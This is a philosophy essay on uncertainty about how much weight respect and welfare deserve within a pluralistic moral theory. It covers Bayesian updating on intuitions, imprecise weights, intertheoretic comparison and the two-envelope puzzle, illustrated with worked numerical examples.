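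Chang calls this kind of loss normative leakage and thinks it can be permissible. In her view, people can rationally change direction even when they lose something by it. This is plausible for careers, where a few years as a designer may be worth having even if someone then becomes a banker on worse terms. It is less plausible for Gita, who gave up half a unit of good within a day and gained nothing in return.

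### Under-defined values

Broome and Chang discuss what is better, while Lukas Gloor reaches a similar view about what a person values. In *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, the last of a series of posts against moral realism, he argues that talk of moral uncertainty often conflates several things. These include uncertainty about our idealised values, meaning what we would value if we were perfectly wise and informed, and having under-defined values. Someone's values are under-defined if there is no uniquely correct way to identify them, even given everything there is to know about her.

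Gloor imagines a comfortable retreat with unlimited time, a superintelligent adviser and the ability to run experiments on simulated copies of oneself. A person who went through this process several times might end up with the same values each time, or with different ones depending on the order in which she met the arguments or the people around her. Suppose Dina went through it ten times. If she settled on a weight close to 0.55 every time, her uncertainty today would be about something definite. If the results were scattered between 0.2 and 0.6, Gloor's account implies that her values are under-defined in that range, and her credences of 0.5 would misdescribe her situation.

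Gloor doesn't discuss weights inside a pluralistic theory, but his account fits them well. He thinks people partly discover their idealised values and partly have to create them, by forming convictions at some point instead of waiting for reflection to produce them. He doesn't object to someone leaving her values under-defined on purpose, but he sees a danger that she might do it by accident, because she assumes the answer is already there and keeps waiting for it.

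A moral realist would interpret the ten results differently. If ten thermometers give ten different readings for the same bath, we conclude that the thermometers are unreliable, not that the water has no temperature. Scattered results would show that the weight is indeterminate only if the weight depends on what Dina would end up valuing. Gloor accepts something like that dependence and a realist doesn't, so the thought experiment can't settle their disagreement.

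### Ignorance instead of indeterminacy

*Epistemicism and Commensurability* takes the realist's side in a related dispute about why some options seem incommensurable. It defends the epistemic explanation, that they seem so because of our ignorance, against Broome's appeal to vagueness and Chang's appeal to incommensurability.

A defender of this explanation has a good reply to the test by small improvements. The test requires that neither option is better, not just that nobody can tell which is better. Suppose the true weight is 0.45. Then keeping the promise is worth 4.5, and breaking it to do 8 units of good is worth 4.4. If breaking it would do 8.5 units, it is worth 4.675, so the small improvement changes which option is better. But someone who knew only that the weight was between 0.2 and 0.6 wouldn't notice, and the choice would look to her just as it looks to Gita.

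Andersson and Herlitz don't think the problem is a lack of knowledge, because studying the options or consulting experts wouldn't help. But some ignorance is permanent. Nobody will ever know how many hairs Julius Caesar had when he died, although there was an exact number.

Caesar's head determined how many hairs he had, but nothing comparable seems to make 0.45 the correct weight for a promise rather than 0.46. A realist could reply that the weight is a basic fact, as the strength of gravity may be. But Cavendish and later physicists could measure gravity, and nothing like their experiments supports an exact weight for promises. The epistemic explanation is therefore possible, but it requires accepting an exact weight without that kind of evidence.

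But Gita's view has a similar problem. If it is incredible that morality contains the number 0.45, it is not much easier to believe that it contains the limits 0.2 and 0.6. She could say that the limits are vague too, or that they are exact but she doesn't know them. If she says the second, she accepts some ignorance of the kind she hoped to avoid.

### Being unsure whether the weights are determinate

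Neither explanation is clearly right, so it would be reasonable to divide one's credence between them. Hal is certain of pluralism, but he has credence 0.5 that the weight on respect is exactly 0.6 and 0.5 that every weight from 0.2 to 0.6 is permissible. He can average each permissible weight with 0.6, which gives results from 0.4 to 0.6. Keeping the promise is better only if the weight is above 0.444, so he may keep it or not.

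This would change if Hal's credence that the weight is exactly 0.6 rose above about 0.611. At a credence of 0.7, for example, his averages would run from 0.48 to 0.6, and he should keep the promise. So he has something to learn, even though he thinks there may be no exact weight to find.

Hal's calculation is a simple case of the model in Carr's paper on the "hard problem". Carr asks how to act when some of the moral theories you have credence in only rank options, and don't measure how much better one is than another. She doubts that any credible theory is so uninformative. Such a theory could rank giving $5,000 to a malaria charity above giving $4,999, and both above bombing a school, but it couldn't imply that the bombing is much worse than either gift. More plausibly, theories measure such differences imprecisely. Carr therefore represents choiceworthiness according to a theory by a set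 of functions, each a permissible way of making the theory precise. A theory that only ranks options is the extreme case, in which the functions share only their ranking of the options.

Averaging is difficult when someone has credence in two imprecise theories. She has to combine a precise version of one with a precise version of the other, and it isn't clear which versions go together. Suppose Hal now has credence 0.5 that the permissible weights run from 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.5 that they run from 0.3 to 0.7.

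| How Hal combines the weights | Average weight on respect | What he may do |
|---|---|---|
| Low with low (0.2 with 0.3) and high with high (0.6 with 0.7) | 0.25 to 0.65 | Either |
| Low with high (0.2 with 0.7) and high with low (0.6 with 0.3) | 0.45 throughout | Keep the promise |

Whether Hal may break his promise shouldn't depend on an arbitrary feature of the model. Carr worries that the pairings don't correspond to anything in moral reality. The two theories are rivals, and it is hard to see why one way of making the first precise should be paired with any particular way of making the second precise.

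One response is to ignore the pairings and use only each theory's highest and lowest values for an option. Carr objects that this discards too much information. Suppose two restaurants have the same highest and lowest values. A $1 discount at the first would make it definitely better than it was, but not definitely better than the second. The test by small improvements depends on that difference, which the highest and lowest values alone can't represent.

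Another response is to allow every pairing, but this would include pairings that get some comparisons between theories wrong. Suppose two theories agree entirely about the imprecise value of self-realisation, but only one holds that happiness matters as well. For an act that produces both self-realisation and happiness, the theory that values happiness definitely gives the higher value, even if the two ranges overlap. On some pairings, however, it would give the lower value.

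Carr is content to allow some pairings and not others, but she prefers to avoid comparing whole theories. As in her earlier proposal, a person has credences about how choiceworthy the options actually are, but now they can include credences in hypotheses on which this is indeterminate. She specifies the hypotheses in relation to each other from the start. Hal's second hypothesis can be that the weight on respect is indeterminate in the same way as on the first, but definitely higher by 0.1. Low weights on one hypothesis are then paired with low weights on the other, and he may keep the promise or break it. If he doesn't know whether the hypotheses are related in this way, he can have credences about that too.

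## Whether evidence can bear on the weights without bearing on the theory

When Alan consulted his friend about the doctor, her opinion could only change his view of the weights, because he was already certain of pluralism. Most people who find pluralism attractive aren't certain of it, so learning something that supports a high weight on respect may also change how confident they are in pluralism.

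### What could count as evidence

Intuitions about cases are the most obvious candidate for such evidence. In *A Bayesian Analysis of Debunking Arguments in Ethics*, Yeo treats the fact that you have an intuition as the evidence, and distinguishes this from your final confidence in the moral claim. You could feel strongly that a lie would be wrong and still conclude that it would be right. In Yeo's main example, someone starts with credence 0.5 in a moral claim. She thinks she would have the intuition with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.1 if it were false, so having it raises her credence to 0.9.

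A debunking argument then gives her a reason to distrust the intuition's source. Perhaps we feel strongly about promises only because our ancestors did better when their neighbours thought them reliable. If this explanation makes her equally likely to have the intuition whether or not the claim is true, and is not itself evidence about the claim, her credence should go back to 0.5. Yeo points out that debunking arguments affect only people who had treated the intuition as evidence, and that they show we should reduce our confidence by some amount, not that it should fall below a particular level. So a debunking explanation of our feelings about promises would remove a reason to think that promises matter a lot, without giving us a reason to think that they matter little.

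In *Bayesian Variations*, Vallinder (2018) considers testimony, feelings of guilt and the track records of moral theories. He thinks it is often reasonable to become more confident in a moral claim because a wise and reflective person asserts it. But he doubts that we could often justify adopting a moral expert's credences, for the same reason that Alan couldn't easily check his friend's reliability.

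Guilt is evidence of wrongdoing for someone who thinks the two tend to go together and didn't already know she would feel guilty. But it is harder to use as evidence about weights. Ross thought we should feel compunction even when we are right to break a promise. If so, the feeling may support the view that promises matter in themselves, but to learn from it how much they matter, we would first have to know how strong it ought to be.

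Vallinder's example of a track record is that of Jeremy Bentham, the early utilitarian, who defended equal rights for women, the decriminalisation of homosexual acts and the protection of animals when few others did. Kant condemned homosexuality and thought it permissible to kill children born outside marriage. Vallinder suggests that this contrast could in principle support utilitarianism over Kant's ethics, but warns that the examples may be selective and may reflect the two men's temperaments more than their theories. A pluralist could also read the contrast as evidence that welfare has a high weight, so the same evidence might support a change of theory, a change of weight or both.

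Arguments are harder to treat as evidence. Some show what a theory entails, but ordinary conditionalization can't represent that as learning. Others introduce a possibility that someone had never considered, so she had no earlier credence in it to revise.

### Whether necessary truths can have probabilities

Many philosophers think that basic moral truths are necessary, so that if utilitarianism is true, it would still have been true if history had gone differently. Philosophers often model a claim as a set of possible worlds, or complete ways things could have been, and assign probabilities to those sets. If 0.6 is necessarily the correct weight on respect, "w = 0.6" is true in every possible world and "w = 0.2" is true in none. The first claim must then have probability 1 and the second 0, and no evidence can change either probability.

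The usual reply is that credences describe what is possible for all we know. Vallinder imagines someone in the early nineteenth century betting that water is not H₂O. If water is necessarily H₂O, the bet could not have been won in any possible world, but it was not irrational to be unsure of this before chemists worked it out. Yeo likewise thinks we can use Bayesian methods to study rational degrees of belief about morality even if moral truths are necessary.

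Vallinder also gives a formal model for this reply, in which each possibility pairs a way the world might be in non-moral respects with a moral theory that might be correct. Some pairs contain a theory with w = 0.2 and others a theory with w = 0.6, so both values of w can have probabilities between 0 and 1. We can also ask how likely a person is to have a certain intuition if w = 0.2, which would make no sense if w = 0.2 had probability 0.

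Vallinder represents moral theories using a framework that Franz Dietrich and Christian List published in 2017. In this framework, a theory specifies which properties of the options matter in each choice and ranks combinations of those properties. Dina's two versions of pluralism both count respect and welfare, and differ only in how they rank combinations of the two. Carl's theories also differ in which properties matter. The framework therefore lets us describe doubt about weights without treating it as doubt about what matters.

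### Whether moral credences should obey the probability rules

Cohen and colleagues tested whether people's moral confidence follows one of the rules of probability. Vallinder asks whether it should follow the rules of probability. He assumes that moral judgements are beliefs and examines four standard arguments originally made about other kinds of belief.

The first argument is the familiar one about bets that are bound to lose money. If Dina had credence 0.6 in each of her two weights, she would pay 60p each for two £1 tickets, only one of which could win. It is hard to see who could settle such a bet, but Vallinder replies that we can imagine God announcing the answer. A more serious problem is that the value of money may depend on which moral theory is true. Vallinder avoids this by following David Christensen, who argues that a guaranteed loss reveals a defect in the beliefs of an agent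 who cares only about money. Vallinder thinks that, on this reading, the argument works about as well for moral claims as for others, unless it is irrational to value bets in a way that conflicts with one's moral convictions.

The second argument is about accuracy. We can measure the error in a person's credences by squaring the distance of each from the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, and adding the squares. If Dina has credence 0.6 in each weight, her total error is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whichever weight is correct. With credence 0.5 in each, it would be 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Dina can therefore work out, without knowing w, that credences of 0.5 would be more accurate than hers. Vallinder sees no special difficulty here for moral claims, as long as we count both weights as possible for Dina. If we counted only the weight that is necessarily correct, the argument would require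 her to be certain of it already.

The third argument starts from someone's judgements about which uncertain options are better. If her judgements meet certain conditions, we can represent her as maximising expected value with a particular set of credences. Vallinder rejects this as a general defence of moral credences because the representation would treat all moral theories as comparable in value, and he thinks some prominent ones aren't.

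The fourth argument starts from judgements about which claims are more likely, so it doesn't need those comparisons. But to get exact credences from it, a person must be able to say of any two claims that one is more likely or that they are equally likely. Vallinder thinks moral evidence is often too sparse for this. Physicists have measured Planck's constant to at least ten significant figures, but he says that if utility and equality both matter, we will probably never know the conversion rate between them as precisely. He concludes that the argument permits exact moral credences but requires only imprecise ones, which we can represent by a range.

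A range of credences is different from a range of weights. Dina could think that one exact weight is correct and have an imprecise credence, anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7, that this weight is 0.6. Gita, by contrast, thinks that no exact weight is correct.

Vallinder gives people who accept the betting or accuracy arguments for ordinary beliefs good reason to accept them for moral beliefs too. He adds that similar arguments exist for conditionalization.

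### Updating on the theory and the weight together

Iris has credence 0.5 in utilitarianism and 0.5 in pluralism. Given pluralism, she thinks that w is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6, so her credence in each version is 0.25. She considers the doctor who can tell a patient either an upsetting truth or a comforting lie, and after careful thought she has the intuition that the doctor should tell the truth. She thinks that she would have this intuition with probability 0.3 if w = 0.2 and 0.6 if w = 0.6. Its probability given pluralism is therefore

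0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.45.

By Bayes' theorem, her new credence in w = 0.6, given pluralism, is

(0.5 × 0.6) / 0.45 = 2/3.

This calculation doesn't involve utilitarianism, so Iris should now think that w = 0.6 is twice as likely as w = 0.2, however well or badly utilitarianism predicts the intuition.

Her credence in pluralism is a different matter. If q is the probability that she would have the intuition given utilitarianism, her new credence in pluralism is

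(0.5 × 0.45) / (0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × q) = 0.45 / (0.45 + q).

| q | Credence in pluralism | Credence in w = 0.6 | Credence in w = 0.6, given pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intuition | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.692 | 0.462 | 0.667 |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 0.6 | 0.429 | 0.286 | 0.667 |

The right value for q depends partly on what kind of utilitarianism Iris has in mind. Act utilitarians think the doctor should do whatever would do most good on this occasion, which is to lie, so q might be 0.2 on that view. Rule utilitarians think people should follow the rules that would do most good if everyone accepted them. Patients who expected comforting lies would stop trusting their doctors, so a rule utilitarian may well think the doctor should tell the truth, and q might be 0.6. If Iris is unsure which kind is better, q will be a weighted average and could be 0.45.

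In the last row, pluralism becomes less likely even though the version with w = 0.6 becomes slightly more likely. The whole decrease comes from the version with w = 0.2, which drops from 0.25 to about 0.143.

The example illustrates a general condition. Let E be the evidence, P pluralism, and V₁ to Vₙ its versions. Then

Cr(E given P) = Cr(V₁ given P) × Cr(E given V₁) + … + Cr(Vₙ given P) × Cr(E given Vₙ).

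E changes a person's credences in the weights, given pluralism, if the versions of pluralism she takes seriously differ in how likely they make E. It changes her credence in pluralism if E is more likely, or less likely, given pluralism than if pluralism is false. So E bears on the weights alone when the versions give it different probabilities but their average equals that of the rival theories. Compunction after rightly breaking a promise might bear on pluralism alone. If every version of pluralism makes it equally likely and utilitarianism makes it less likely, it supports pluralism without supporting any particular weight.

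An exact match between the averages would usually be a coincidence, and further evidence would break it. Suppose q is 0.45, so that the first intuition leaves Iris's credence in pluralism at 0.5. She then has a similar intuition about another case, with the same probabilities and independent of the first given each hypothesis. Since she now favours w = 0.6, the probability of the second intuition given pluralism is 2/3 × 0.6 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.5, which is higher than it was for the first. Her credence in pluralism rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.45), or about 0.526.

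If utilitarianism means act utilitarianism, evidence about the weights will tend to be evidence about the theory too. Act utilitarianism is the extreme case of the weighted sum, where w = 0. The difference in value between two options is a linear function of w, so any option that is better at both w = 0 and w = 0.6 is also better at w = 0.2. An intuition that favours 0.6 over 0.2 will therefore usually count against act utilitarianism. Suppose Iris's intuition had instead been that the doctor should lie, and the probability of her having it was 0.7 if w = 0.2, 0.4 if w = 0.6 and 0.8 given utilitarianism. Her credence in w = 0.6, given pluralism, would have fallen to about 0.364, and her credence in pluralism to about 0.407.

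Iris could try to separate the two by asking instead how much promises would matter if pluralism were true. If she asks a friend who has no view about whether it is true, she may have no reason to think that the answer is more likely on one theory than on the other. The answer could then change her view of the weights without changing her credence in pluralism.

### The cost of an adjustable weight

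A pluralist who hasn't settled on a weight can accommodate almost any single intuition about a conflict between respect and welfare. The pluralist can say that w is above 0.5 if Iris thinks the doctor should tell the truth, or below 0.5 if she thinks the doctor should lie. This looks like an unfair advantage over utilitarianism, which has no weight to adjust.

Averaging over the versions removes the advantage. Suppose Iris considers nine promises. Keeping the first is better if w is above 0.1, keeping the second is better if w is above 0.2, and so on up to 0.9. There are 2⁹ = 512 patterns of answers, but only ten fit any value of w, because if w is high enough that she should keep one promise, she should also keep all the earlier ones. Act utilitarianism fits only the pattern on which she should break all nine.

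Suppose for simplicity that Iris's intuitions about these cases are always correct. She has credence 0.5 in each theory and thinks that, given pluralism, w is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each of the ten patterns then has probability 0.1 given pluralism. If she intuits that she should break all nine promises, her credence in utilitarianism rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 0.909, because that intuition had probability 1 given utilitarianism and 0.1 given pluralism.

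Pluralism with w = 0.05 fits all nine intuitions perfectly, so if Iris judged pluralism by its best version, the two theories would do equally well. But she had spread her credence over many weights, most of which would have led her to expect a different pattern. Utilitarianism made the riskier prediction, since any of the other nine patterns would have refuted it.

This penalty follows from the ordinary rules of probability, so Iris doesn't need to add a further penalty for the inelegance she sees in adjustable weights. But the size of the original penalty depends on her prior credences about the weights. A pluralist who had always expected w to be below 0.1 would face no penalty.

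That makes the penalty difficult to apply in practice. Nearly everyone has had intuitions about promises since childhood, so nobody chooses credences for the weights without already knowing much of the evidence. A pluralist who notices that welfare usually wins could sincerely say that she never expected anything else. She could partly remedy this by committing to a range of weights before considering cases that are new to her.

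### A wrong weight or a missing consideration

Sometimes no weight fits a person's intuitions. Suppose Iris thinks she should keep one promise, which is right only if w is above 0.7, and break another, which is right only if w is below 0.3. One of these intuitions may be mistaken, or she may have misjudged how the options score. But perhaps something else matters too. If the second promise was to a rich man and breaking it would help people in desperate poverty, she may care about who gets the benefit as well as how large it is.

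If the weight is wrong, the mistakes should all be in the same direction. A theory that gives respect too little weight will keep recommending that we break promises when doing so seems wrong, and a single increase in w will correct many of these verdicts. If the theory is missing a consideration, changing w to correct some verdicts will tend to make others wrong, and the verdicts that remain wrong should have some other feature in common.

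Iris can test this more directly with a pair of cases that have the same scores on respect and welfare but differ in who benefits. The two cases get the same value under every weight, and also under any theory on which respect and welfare interact, as long as nothing else affects the result. If her intuitions about the two cases still differ after she has checked the scores, changing w can't account for the difference.

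A defender of the two-consideration theory could reply that neglecting the poor shows a lack of respect, so the scores were never the same. This may be right, but if she redescribes the scores whenever an intuition conflicts with her theory, "respect" will come to mean everything except welfare. Her theory will then be much more flexible, and she should spread her credence over all the ways of scoring respect that she was prepared to accept.

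Suppose, though, that Iris had never thought about who gets the benefit. Vallinder argues that conditionalization can't describe what happens when someone first considers a possibility. His example is Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1971 story in which a music society kidnaps you and connects your kidneys to an unconscious violinist. He will die if you disconnect yourself in the next nine months. Before reading the story, you probably had no credence, exact or imprecise, about whether you would have to stay connected.

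Vallinder calls this awareness growth and distinguishes two forms. In a refinement, someone divides a possibility she already recognised, such as when she realises that a warm, clear day could be windy or calm. In an expansion, she adds a new possibility, such as when she has thought only of clear or rainy skies and then remembers snow. A pluralist who had never asked how much respect matters, and now distinguishes w = 0.2 from w = 0.6, has refined her view of pluralism. If Alan is certain that only respect and welfare matter, and then thinks of fairness for the first time, he has to expand his set of possibilities.

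Alan could try to prepare for this by reserving some credence for the hypothesis that something else matters. Vallinder notes the objection that this requires people to assign a probability to something they don't understand. Alan would also find it hard to update his credence in the hypothesis, since he could hardly say how likely an intuition would be if some consideration he had never thought of mattered.

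Awareness growth can also weaken a certainty that conditionalization would leave fixed. Once Alan has thought of fairness, he may give some credence to a theory that includes it. Vallinder thinks rationality constrains such changes much less tightly than it constrains conditionalization.

Alan should check what his evidence was before he keeps the ratio between his credences in the two weights. Suppose he has credence 2/3 in w = 0.6 and 1/3 in w = 0.2, and now gives 0.25 to the new theory. Keeping the ratio would lower the first two credences to 0.5 and 0.25. But if he had favoured a high weight on respect because of cases in which breaking a promise also seemed unfair, fairness may explain those intuitions, and he would have less reason to think that w is high.

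### Learning weights from other people's judgements

In *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) model how people might learn to trade off the welfare of different individuals, such as relatives, members of their own group and strangers. The weights people learn in this model measure how much one person's welfare counts against another's.

The model has three parts. The first calculates an action's value from its effects on different people, using a weight for how much each person matters. This calculation is recursive, so what is good for one person can depend on what is good for others she cares about. The second part is hierarchical Bayesian inference, in which the learner uses people's actions and judgements to draw conclusions at more than one level. The third is two higher-order values that lead the learner to bring her weights closer to other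 people's and to make her weights consistent with her own attachments and feelings.

An example shows why the levels matter. Suppose a child thinks her community is equally likely to be strict or relaxed about promises. Each adult would keep a certain inconvenient promise with probability 0.8 in a strict community and 0.4 in a relaxed one, so she expects a stranger to keep it with probability 0.6. She then sees three adults keep such promises. The probability of this is 0.8³ = 0.512 in a strict community and 0.4³ = 0.064 in a relaxed one, so her credence that the community is strict rises to 8/9. She should now expect a fourth adult, whom she has never met, to keep the promise with probability about 0.756.

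In Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' simulations, a learner who has seen a few people make decisions can judge situations she has never seen and people she has never met. Values in the model also change over time, greatly within a few generations under some conditions and much more slowly under others.

The learner assumes that morality involves trading off people's welfare, and she uses the evidence to find the weights. This is close to learning the contents of a theory while holding the theory fixed. But the weights she finds are the ones that people around her use. If they care too little about outsiders, she will correctly infer that they give outsiders a low weight, and if she follows their example, she will do the same.

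Iris could still use what she learns about her community as evidence about the true weight, but she would need an estimate of how reliable its judgements are. She can't get this from the model, because it explains how people acquire a morality without assuming that the morality is correct.

### Whether people separate uncertain facts from uncertain values

Iris knew all the relevant facts about the doctor, so her doubt was purely moral. In ordinary life, moral and factual doubt usually occur together, and people may not distinguish them. Theisen (2024), in *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty*, reports two studies with Markus Germar that examined whether people do.

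In the first study, 265 people each described a situation in which they were unsure what would have been morally right, then rated statements about why they were unsure. Their answers fell into three reliable groups. Two concerned facts (missing information and unclear consequences), and the third concerned values, for example having conflicting moral arguments in mind.

In the second study, 402 people each rated eight scenarios about an oil ship in distress or a company facing public criticism. The researchers varied whether the effects of an option were known and whether the options served different values. For example, the company might have to choose between two climate policies, or between a climate policy and one to protect its workers. Uncertain effects mainly raised people's scores for factual uncertainty, and conflicts of value mainly raised their scores for normative uncertainty,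 which is Theisen's term for uncertainty about values.

Each change also affected the other score, but less, and the two scores were highly correlated (0.781). Theisen thinks this is partly because both scores also measure how uncertain people are overall. When the researchers controlled for overall certainty, each change affected its own score more selectively. So people can apparently tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart, though imperfectly.

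The studies don't distinguish Carl from Dina. Each could agree with the statement about having different moral views which lead to different evaluations of the act, and both would score highly for normative uncertainty. Carl would mean that he doesn't know which of two considerations matters, and Dina would mean that she doesn't know how much each one matters.

Theisen also asked people what they take normative uncertainty to be about. In one study, the most common answer was that it is a kind of ambivalence. In a second, which distinguished the possible answers more sharply, more than two-thirds of responses described it as uncertainty about personal or cultural values, and the most common reason people gave for trying to resolve it was to learn about themselves and their views. Someone who thinks of it this way can still use Bayes' theorem to learn how much promises matter to her. Her intuitions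 may be much better evidence about that than about a moral truth that doesn't depend on what she values.

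## Whether versions of one theory share a unit of value

Evidence changes Dina's credences in her two weights. To act on those credences, she has to average an option's value over the two versions of her theory, which requires a common unit. Rival theories may not share one. Dina seems to avoid this problem because she has only one theory, which should have a single scale. If that were right, uncertainty about a theory's contents would be easier to act on than uncertainty between theories.

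### Hudson and Gracely on comparing theories

In 1989, J. L. Hudson imagined someone with credence 0.6 in the view that only pleasure is good in itself and 0.4 in the view that only self-realization is. She can produce either 10 units of pleasure and 2 of self-realization, or 9 units of pleasure and 30 of self-realization. The first option is better by one unit on the pleasure view, which is more probable, but the second is better by 28 units on the self-realization view. Perhaps the larger difference should outweigh the lower probability.

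Hudson thought she can't even ask whether it is larger. She is certain that either pleasure or self-realization is worthless, so she is certain that no amount of one is equal in value to an amount of the other. He concluded that she has no reasonable way to take her uncertainty into account. Edward Gracely, who first proposed My Favourite Theory, likewise argued that we can't compare the judgements of different ethical theories.

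Hudson's character is certain of consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. So Hudson did not think that agreeing on a general theory is enough to make comparisons possible. Carl is in a similar position because he thinks that either respect or welfare doesn't matter at all. Dina isn't, because each of her versions sets an exchange rate between respect and welfare, but she also needs an exchange rate between the versions.

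### Agreement about one value

Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, argues that theories sometimes share enough content to provide this second exchange rate. His main example is Clara, who is certain of consequentialism and certain that pleasure is good in itself, but unsure whether beauty is. She has credence p in a theory that values only pleasure and 1 − p in a theory that values both. We can define a unit of beauty as the amount that the second theory considers as good as one unit of pleasure. The expected value of an option is then

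EV = pleasure + (1 − p) × beauty.

If p is 0.6, a concert with 5 units of pleasure and 10 of beauty has an expected value of 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 9, so it beats a meal with 8 units of pleasure. Clara could divide her credence among any number of theories with different exchange rates between pleasure and beauty. As long as they all agree about pleasure, she can use it to put them on one scale.

Tarsney thinks that a pluralistic theory can also connect two theories that have nothing in common. Suppose Carl gives a tiny credence to Beth's theory, on which a point of respect is worth 0.4 and a point of welfare 0.6. If a point of respect is worth the same on the respect-only theory as on Beth's, keeping the promise is worth 4 on the respect-only theory, instead of Carl's original 10. If a point of welfare is worth the same on the welfare-only theory as on Beth's, breaking the promise is worth 4.8 on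 the welfare-only theory, instead of his original 8. Carl should then keep the promise only if his credence in the respect-only theory is above about 0.545, instead of 0.444.

Hudson might object that Carl has taken his exchange rate from a theory he thinks is almost certainly false. Tarsney answers this kind of worry by arguing that a person's credence in the pluralistic theory can justify the comparison even if the theory is false, provided that rationality requires people to maximise expected value where they can.

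Clara's method depends on the stipulation that she has no doubt about the value of pleasure. But two theories can both count pleasure as good and still give it different importance. Tarsney imagines that Clara would accept the pleasure-only theory if moral values are independent of what anyone thinks, and pluralism if morality is only the pursuit of what we happen to value. She would then have no obvious reason to think that a unit of pleasure matters equally on both theories.

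### Three ways to average two weights

Dina's versions share two considerations, so she could hold either one fixed. If w = 0.2, a point of respect is worth 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 points of welfare. If w = 0.6, it is worth 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 points.

Suppose Dina treats welfare as Clara treats pleasure, and gives each point a value of 1 on both versions. Breaking the promise is then worth 8 on either version. Keeping it is worth 2.5 on one version and 15 on the other, for an average of 8.75, so she should keep it.

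If she gives each point of respect a value of 1 instead, keeping the promise is worth 10 either way. A point of welfare is worth 4 if w = 0.2 and about 0.667 if w = 0.6. Breaking the promise is therefore worth 32 or about 5.33. The average is about 18.7, which is more than 10, so she should break it.

| What Dina holds fixed | Keeping the promise | Breaking it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a point of welfare | 8.75 | 8 | Keep |
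| Sum of the two weights | 4 | 4.8 | Break |
| Value of a point of respect | 10 | 18.7 | Break |

She has the same credences in the same versions in every row. In each case, her uncertainty gives more weight to the consideration whose value she doesn't hold fixed, because the possibility that it is very valuable greatly raises its average value.

Dina can't work out which row to use from the versions themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains that expected utility theory can define utilities by their role in determining which options are permissible, including options with uncertain outcomes. If we double every value in a version, it still permits the same choices. But doubling the values in only one of Dina's versions can change which option has the higher average.

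When Dina stops making the weights add up to 1 and holds welfare fixed, the values in the version with w = 0.6 double relative to those in the other version. This has the same effect on her choices as doubling the odds of the version with w = 0.6. Alan's odds on that weight doubled when he heard his friend's opinion about the doctor. So the change of unit affects Dina's choices exactly as the friend's opinion affected Alan's, although Dina has learned nothing.

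The expected values for the choices facing Alan, Dina, Ella and Hal all assume weights that add up to 1. This convention also holds a value fixed, because an outcome with one point of respect and one point of welfare is worth w + (1 − w) = 1 on every version of the theory. It therefore assumes that if respect matters more than Dina thought, welfare matters less by the same amount.

Alan's change of mind depended on this. If he had held welfare fixed, he would have preferred keeping the promise even before he asked his friend. If he had held respect fixed, he would have preferred breaking it even after he asked, by about 14.2 to 10. But his credences in the two weights would have changed in the same way whichever he held fixed, because Bayes' theorem uses only the probabilities of the evidence. He therefore needs a common unit to act on a partial answer, but not to learn the weights.

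Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, distinguishes two problems that explain why having one theory doesn't help Dina more. The Reference Problem is that rival theories may disagree about what makes an act choiceworthy, so that their figures measure different things. The Scale Problem is that even theories that agree about this can each use many equivalent scales, and nothing in the theories determines how to line them up. Makins's example of the Scale Problem is someone who is certain that healthcare should give priority to people who are worse off, but doesn't know exactly how much. Dina likewise has the Scale Problem without the Reference Problem.

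### The two envelopes

Dina's difficulty resembles the two-envelope puzzle. Someone gives you one of two envelopes and tells you that one contains twice as much money as the other. The other envelope seems equally likely to contain double your amount or half of it. On average that is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 times what you have, so it seems you should swap. But after swapping, you could use the same argument to swap back.

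On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik gives a moral version in which you can spare either one human or two elephants from pain. He assumes for simplicity that each elephant has a quarter as many neurons as the human. You have credence 0.5 that every individual counts equally and 0.5 that individuals count in proportion to their neurons. If sparing the human is worth 1, sparing the elephants is worth 2 on the first view and 0.5 on the second, which averages 1.25. If sparing the elephants is worth 1, sparing the human is worth 0.5 on the first view and 2 on the second, which also averages 1.25. So you should apparently spare whichever you didn't use as the unit.

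Tomasik thinks the puzzle has a solution when the uncertainty is factual. Suppose pleasure is all that matters. The human would have 1 unit of it, and the elephants are equally likely to have 0.5 units or 2 units between them. Creating the elephants is worth 1.25 units on average, so we should prefer them to the human. The argument for preferring the human fails because it compares ratios and ignores how much pleasure is at stake in each case. But someone who is unsure how much elephants matter morally has two utility functions, and Tomasik sees no correct way to put them on one scale.

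He thinks the same problem arises inside a pluralistic view, such as his own formula f(s) + w for an animal's value, where f(s) depends on brain size and w is the fixed value of being an individual. Suppose f(s) is 500 for one animal and 10 for another, and w is equally likely to be 1 or 10¹⁰⁰. The two animals then have almost the same average value, because the enormous possible value of w dominates both averages. If we instead divide everything by w, so that being an individual is always worth 1, the averages are about 251 and 6, and brain size matters a great deal.

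Tomasik prefers to treat the competing views as factions in a parliament that bargain with each other and divide resources between their projects. This could help Dina divide a charitable budget, but it is less useful for a single promise, which she must either keep or break. Variance normalization also doesn't help her, because it gives both options an average of 0.

### What explains the weights

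In *Rationality and Moral Risk*, Tarsney (2017) suggests that we can compare theories by looking at why they give things the weight they do. He counts the claims that justify or explain a theory's values as part of its content.

His example is Simone, who is divided between classical utilitarianism and a theory that gives the interests of people below some threshold of wellbeing twice the weight of everyone else's. Whether the second theory gives badly off people's interests more weight than utilitarianism does, or well-off people's interests less, depends on the reason for the difference. If the reason is that deprivation is bad in addition to the suffering it causes, the interests of the badly off get more weight. If the reason is that people who already have enough can't reasonably demand that others treat their interests as equally important, the interests of the well-off get less.

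Suppose, similarly, that Dina has always been sure how much the strangers' needs matter, but wonders whether breaking a promise also wrongs people by treating their trust as a mere convenience. Then her uncertainty is about respect, so she should hold the value of welfare fixed across the versions of her theory and keep the promise. But if she is sure how strongly a promise binds her and unsure how much the strangers can ask of her, she should hold the value of respect fixed and break the promise.

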